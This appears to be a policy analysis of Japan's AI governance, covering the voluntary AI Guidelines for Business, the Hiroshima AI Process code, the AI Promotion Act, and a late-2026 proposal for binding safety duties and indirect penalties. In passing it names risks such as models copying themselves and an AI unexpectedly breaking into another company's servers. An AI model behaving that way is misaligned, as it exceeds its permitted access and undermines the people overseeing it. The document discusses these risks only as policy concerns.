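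A company that fine-tunes a model and sells the resulting system is both a developer and a provider. This could matter a great deal in Japan if firms there mostly adapt models from abroad, because they would take on a developer's responsibilities for a system whose original training they didn't see. Under the guidelines, they should first check the model's licence, training data and authenticity, but they can do so only as far as the original developer discloses this information.

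The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because technology alone cannot determine whether a result is discriminatory. Discrimination has become more prominent as a topic since the expert group's report.

All these additions have made the guidelines long. METI's *第七回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025) records a complaint in the opening remarks of the study group's November 2025 meeting that the guidelines were excessively bloated. The remarks also included a new purpose for the guidelines, which is to help companies put the AI Promotion Act's basic policy into practice. METI responded to the complaint with a draft handbook for beginners, and MIC with a chatbot that helps readers find the right passage.

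Ver. 1.2 was still the latest version in autumn 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reported that MIC's panel began work on the next one on 30 October, with publication due in March 2027. The plan is to reorganise the measures for agents and physical AI by role, including minimal permissions and ways of stopping a system that misbehaves. A separate expert group is reworking the list of risks. It met three times between August and October, and the secretariat has not published its papers for any of the meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Withholding the papers fits poorly with agile governance, which depends on explaining the process to outsiders.

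The pace is also slower than the word "agile" suggests. In July 2025 METI expected one or two updates a year. The ministries added material on AI agents in March 2025, defined agents in March 2026 and plan to organise the measures properly in March 2027. This is faster than most legislation, but AI agents have advanced greatly over the same two years.

### Influence abroad

Japan's clearest international achievement is the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 launched it after the May 2023 summit that Japan hosted in Hiroshima, to work out international rules for generative AI. In October the G7 leaders endorsed a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. In December the digital ministers adopted the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which includes 12 guiding principles for everyone who works with AI.

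Under the Code, which is not legally binding, developers should test their systems before release and at other stages of the systems' lifecycle. They should look for risks that include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Developers should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect the models from theft, and share information about incidents.

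Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme in which developers explain how they follow the Code. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese companies. This is a modest result that depends heavily on Japan. The process has wider political support, and MIC counted 65 members that month in its Friends Group of supporting countries and regions. Participants in the reporting scheme said that it improved coordination between their teams and let them compare their practices with international standards. These benefits to the companies are little evidence of whether AI became safer.

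The G7 texts don't support crediting METI's expert group with any of this. Neither the 12 principles nor the Code, which MIC and METI reproduce in Ver. 1.2, mentions agile governance. The closest passage says developers should regularly update their risk management policies, which is ordinary risk management without agile governance's outer loop. The Code is a "living document" like the Japanese guidelines, but the ministries trace its content to the OECD's AI principles, which are older than the expert group.

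The guidelines also show clear influence from abroad. In Ver. 1.1, Part 2 D set out principles for companies involved with advanced AI, which the ministries had adapted from the Hiroshima texts. In Ver. 1.2, they replaced their adaptation with the G7's own wording and applied it to companies working with any AI system. The ministries also restructured the Social Principles to match foreign ones, including the OECD's, and Ver. 1.2 refers companies to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses when they decide which risks to address first. Japan led the G7 discussions that produced Part 2 D, however, so the influence there was not purely foreign.

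The same revision weakened the wording on the Code of Conduct. In the English translation of Ver. 1.1, developers of advanced AI "should comply with" the code, whereas in Ver. 1.2 they "are encouraged to refer to" it. Neither phrase creates a legal duty, but the second sets a lower expectation for the companies whose systems could do the most damage.

METI believes foreign interest is growing. The opening remarks at the November 2025 meeting described Japan as a leader in AI governance that was receiving more and more enquiries from abroad, but they did not name any country that had adopted its approach.

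## Has voluntary guidance worked, and why is Japan now adding binding duties?

It is unclear how many Japanese companies follow the voluntary guidelines, or whether AI in Japan is safer because of them. The clearest failure so far is that some AI companies did not cooperate when the government asked them for information. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed binding safety and reporting duties for providers of highly capable AI, and the government is now preparing a bill. For most other risks, the government plans to keep relying on guidelines and existing law.

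### Incentives and monitoring

METI's report offered a few undeveloped ideas for addressing the two weaknesses the expert group had admitted in 2021, a lack of incentives and a lack of checks. The government could publicise the guideline's value to business or reward its use, for example by giving extra points to companies that use it when they bid to supply the state with an AI system. The group thought loose monitoring might be better than strict monitoring. It suggested surveying companies' use of the guideline and, if few were using it, researching why.

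Extra points in government bids would have rewarded the state's suppliers and given officials something to check, but would not have affected firms that sell only to consumers. The law firm White & Case (2026) lists guidelines for government procurement among the points behind the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on AI. But such guidelines can treat every bidder alike, and it is unclear whether any public body has rewarded a company for following METI's guidelines or their successor.

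AI use is easier to measure. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's policy in the journal *Risk Sciences*. According to KeAi Publishing's summary of their review, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed and trial use within firms approached international levels, but the gap in deployment between large and small firms did not narrow. This matters for the guidelines because a firm without the staff to deploy AI is unlikely to have the staff for a gap analysis.

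These findings don't show whether anyone follows the guidelines, because a company can try out a chatbot without having read them. Even a reliable count of the companies that follow them wouldn't show whether doing so prevents harm. That would require comparing incidents at companies that do and don't follow them.

Another of Wang and Yokoyama's findings weakens the expert group's argument based on consumer literacy. In the researchers' cross-national surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge but lowest in confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that Japanese reluctance has more to do with trust than with acceptance. If so, more education may achieve little unless companies also have to show that their systems deserve trust.

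### A law without penalties

The government took its first step towards legislation in December 2024, when it adopted the interim report of a panel on AI law. Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reports that the panel wanted to limit legal regulation to matters where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. The panel also thought the government needed a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information.

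The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the Act took full effect on 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), Japan adopted the Act because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were anxious about the technology. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every minister.

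Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business have a duty to cooperate with national and local policy. Article 16 requires the government to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or other necessary measures. A company that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty under either article.

The budget reflects the same priorities. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* puts planned spending on AI governance at 1.1 billion yen, compared with more than 387.3 billion yen for a model to run robots and other physical AI.

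On 19 December 2025 the government issued a guideline under Article 13 on the appropriate development and use of AI. It covers overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains that the guideline does not define "appropriateness" or set mandatory standards, and that it encourages each company to take measures that suit its own circumstances. Companies therefore have another voluntary text to read alongside the AI Guidelines for Business.

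The Act also requires an AI Basic Plan, which the government revises every year. It adopted the second plan in July 2026 and promised continuous review. This applies the outer loop of agile governance to the state, but quick revision is less valuable when the people it affects have too little time to respond. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft plan, and it asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guideline.

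### The arguments over soft law

Supporters of soft law, such as former METI official Hiroki Habuka, cite speed, sector expertise and existing law. Speed is the weakest argument in practice, because the ministries have taken a long time to address AI agents. The expertise argument is stronger, at least in fields such as medicine that already have a regulator.

Flexible rules can also be binding. In June 2026, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council called for rules that specify results and are reviewed constantly and rapidly. Their paper, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026), also supports new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them, along with better enforcement. This is close to what METI's study group on Society 5.0 had wanted.

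Critics mainly complain that enforcement is weak. Wang and Yokoyama partly answer this by arguing that voluntary guidelines can constrain companies, because Japanese agencies have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, ministries coordinate closely with organised business, and companies care about compliance and their reputation. That is plausible for a Japanese bank that will deal with the same officials for decades, but less so for a developer in California, which has much less to lose by ignoring the guidelines.

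Foreign developers pose a separate difficulty because their staff and servers may be abroad. The government included them in a guideline in December 2025, but they can ignore it without penalty. A binding law gives the state more leverage, but the state still has to enforce its orders against them. If it can't, the law will mostly burden Japanese companies.

Victims, who generally have to prove negligence, have gained little from either approach. The Product Liability Act makes claims easier to prove, but its scope is limited, and no liability rule helps when the company cannot pay. A 2025 factsheet from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) lists a draft guide on interpreting and applying civil liability when people use AI. The guide could make the outcome of a lawsuit easier to predict, but it can't change who has to prove negligence or compensate anyone. The November 2026 proposals cover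 preventing and reporting harm and would not legislate on compensation.

Wang and Yokoyama raise two further objections: that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare but very damaging events, and that a law built around promotion may make it harder to introduce regulation later. They see the yearly revision of the Basic Plan as a way to adjust without reopening the law. The plan can change the government's priorities but cannot impose penalties, so revising it only partly answers the first objection. The second now looks less serious, because less than six weeks after KeAi published its summary on 19 October 2026, the government had an outline for adding penalties to the same law.

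### From inquiries to orders

The Cabinet Office set up its working group, the 制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ, because of growing fears that highly capable AI could endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it. The other six members include two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, a representative of the business federation Keidanren, and Naoto Ikegai, who also sat on the expert group. Unlike the expert group, the working group has no consumer representatives.

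At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed where Article 16 fell short. One said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another doubted that officials could demand a report when harm was only likely, because the article presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed. Members also said that sector laws mostly govern how people use AI and do not cover the development and testing of models. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports these remarks from the minutes, which do not name the speakers.

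Others did not want an AI law to try to address every risk, and they feared that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

On 11 November the secretariat proposed separating AI above a certain capability from all other AI, and specified risks from all other risks. It saw a strong need for binding law only where highly capable AI meets a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three combinations. Providers would come first because no sector law covers them, whereas criminal law and sector laws already cover many harmful acts by users.

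The group circulated a fuller outline on 18 November, which 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes in detail. The specified risks are misuse for serious cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by the AI that causes grave disruption. The group also disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, but it did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so outsiders cannot tell how common the refusals were. Even a few refusals matter if they come from companies whose models could do great damage. The expert group's case for guidelines also depends on companies sharing what they know.

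On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, and suggests that the drafters have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

### How the new duties would work

The duties would apply to a company that offers a highly capable AI service with a certain number of users in Japan, wherever the company is based. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kyodo's reporting, gives some examples. The process would run roughly as follows:

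1. The provider takes safety measures. Its AI should refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and should not break into another company's servers unexpectedly.
2. The provider reports serious incidents, and the government can demand further information.
3. If officials find the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, they order it to act.
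5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty. Failing to report can also lead to one.

The working group calls these penalties "indirect" because a provider would not be punished for poor safeguards alone. This gives cooperative companies a chance to correct mistakes, which suits a field where nobody is sure which safeguards work. It also means a company could release a dangerous model, wait for the government to object, and then comply without being penalized. At the first meeting, someone had suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake.

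The 18 November outline gave no amounts. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen, prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and the public naming of companies that don't comply. The working group's papers also compare the thresholds and fines in Western laws:

| | AI covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's proposal | Highly capable services with a certain level of use in Japan; no numerical threshold yet | 100 million yen or a year in prison, according to Faisal |
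| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Presumes "systemic risk" if training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California and other US states | Foundation models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | $1 million |

The EU AI Act is also much broader, since it regulates a list of high-risk uses that Japan would leave to existing laws and guidelines. For a company with annual sales of 1 trillion yen, an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be 30 billion yen, or 300 times the reported Japanese maximum. Japan's maximum is a fixed amount, although METI's study group had proposed fines based on turnover. Japan may therefore have to rely mostly on prison terms and damage to a company's reputation to deter violations.

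The threshold and the role of the AI Safety Institute remain unsettled. A member warned that the computing power needed for a given ability will fall, so the government should also measure what models can do. The working group wants to expand the institute's role but has not yet said how far. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), from a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, proposed that developers around the world should commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before release. That would catch some problems before they harm anyone, whereas incident reports arrive afterwards.

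Companies that build another firm's AI into their own products would be mostly exempt from the new duties. The working group thinks it is reasonable for the original provider to make the AI safe, and is wary of imposing the same duties on companies that build on it. This is less demanding for Japanese firms than the AI Guidelines for Business, under which a company that fine-tunes a foreign model takes on a developer's responsibilities. The approach works badly for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if nobody knows who made it. A member raised that problem in October, and a law aimed at service providers seems unlikely to solve it.

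### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 11 November. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's submissions.

Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It proposed binding rules only for developers of the most advanced models, with government oversight, reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same evaluation and the same report, and to count a report to the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty.

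Google was more cautious. It opposed any duty that a company must meet before releasing a model, and wanted incident reports only for cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. The working group's outline goes further by letting the government collect information when serious harm is merely likely. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of size, country or whether its models are open-weight.

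SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was mainly concerned about competition. It asked the government to request only necessary information, protect trade secrets, and make the rules equally effective for foreign services.

The outline includes foreign services, protects trade secrets and is meant to match other countries' rules, so the companies got much of what they wanted. This does not make the proposals wrong, and Anthropic was asking for duties that would bind itself. But the hearing had the same weakness as the 2021 report, because it gave such a large role to companies that would have to follow the rules.

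### A break with the 2021 advice?

The proposal is formally consistent with the expert group's advice, which was provisional and allowed for exceptions. The working group likewise rejects a single law for all AI risks and wants to add binding duties only where existing law is inadequate. It also follows the 2024 panel's test of whether companies will act voluntarily, and the refusals under Article 16 suggest that some will not. The government is still promoting AI. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported on 29 November that the government was discussing which regulations to relax, with recommendations due around May 2027.

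The substance has changed more. The expert group wanted any binding rules to depend on how AI is used, and trusted experienced sector regulators to apply them. The new duties would depend largely on how capable a model is, regardless of what its customers use it for, and no existing regulator has long experience of judging a model's capability.
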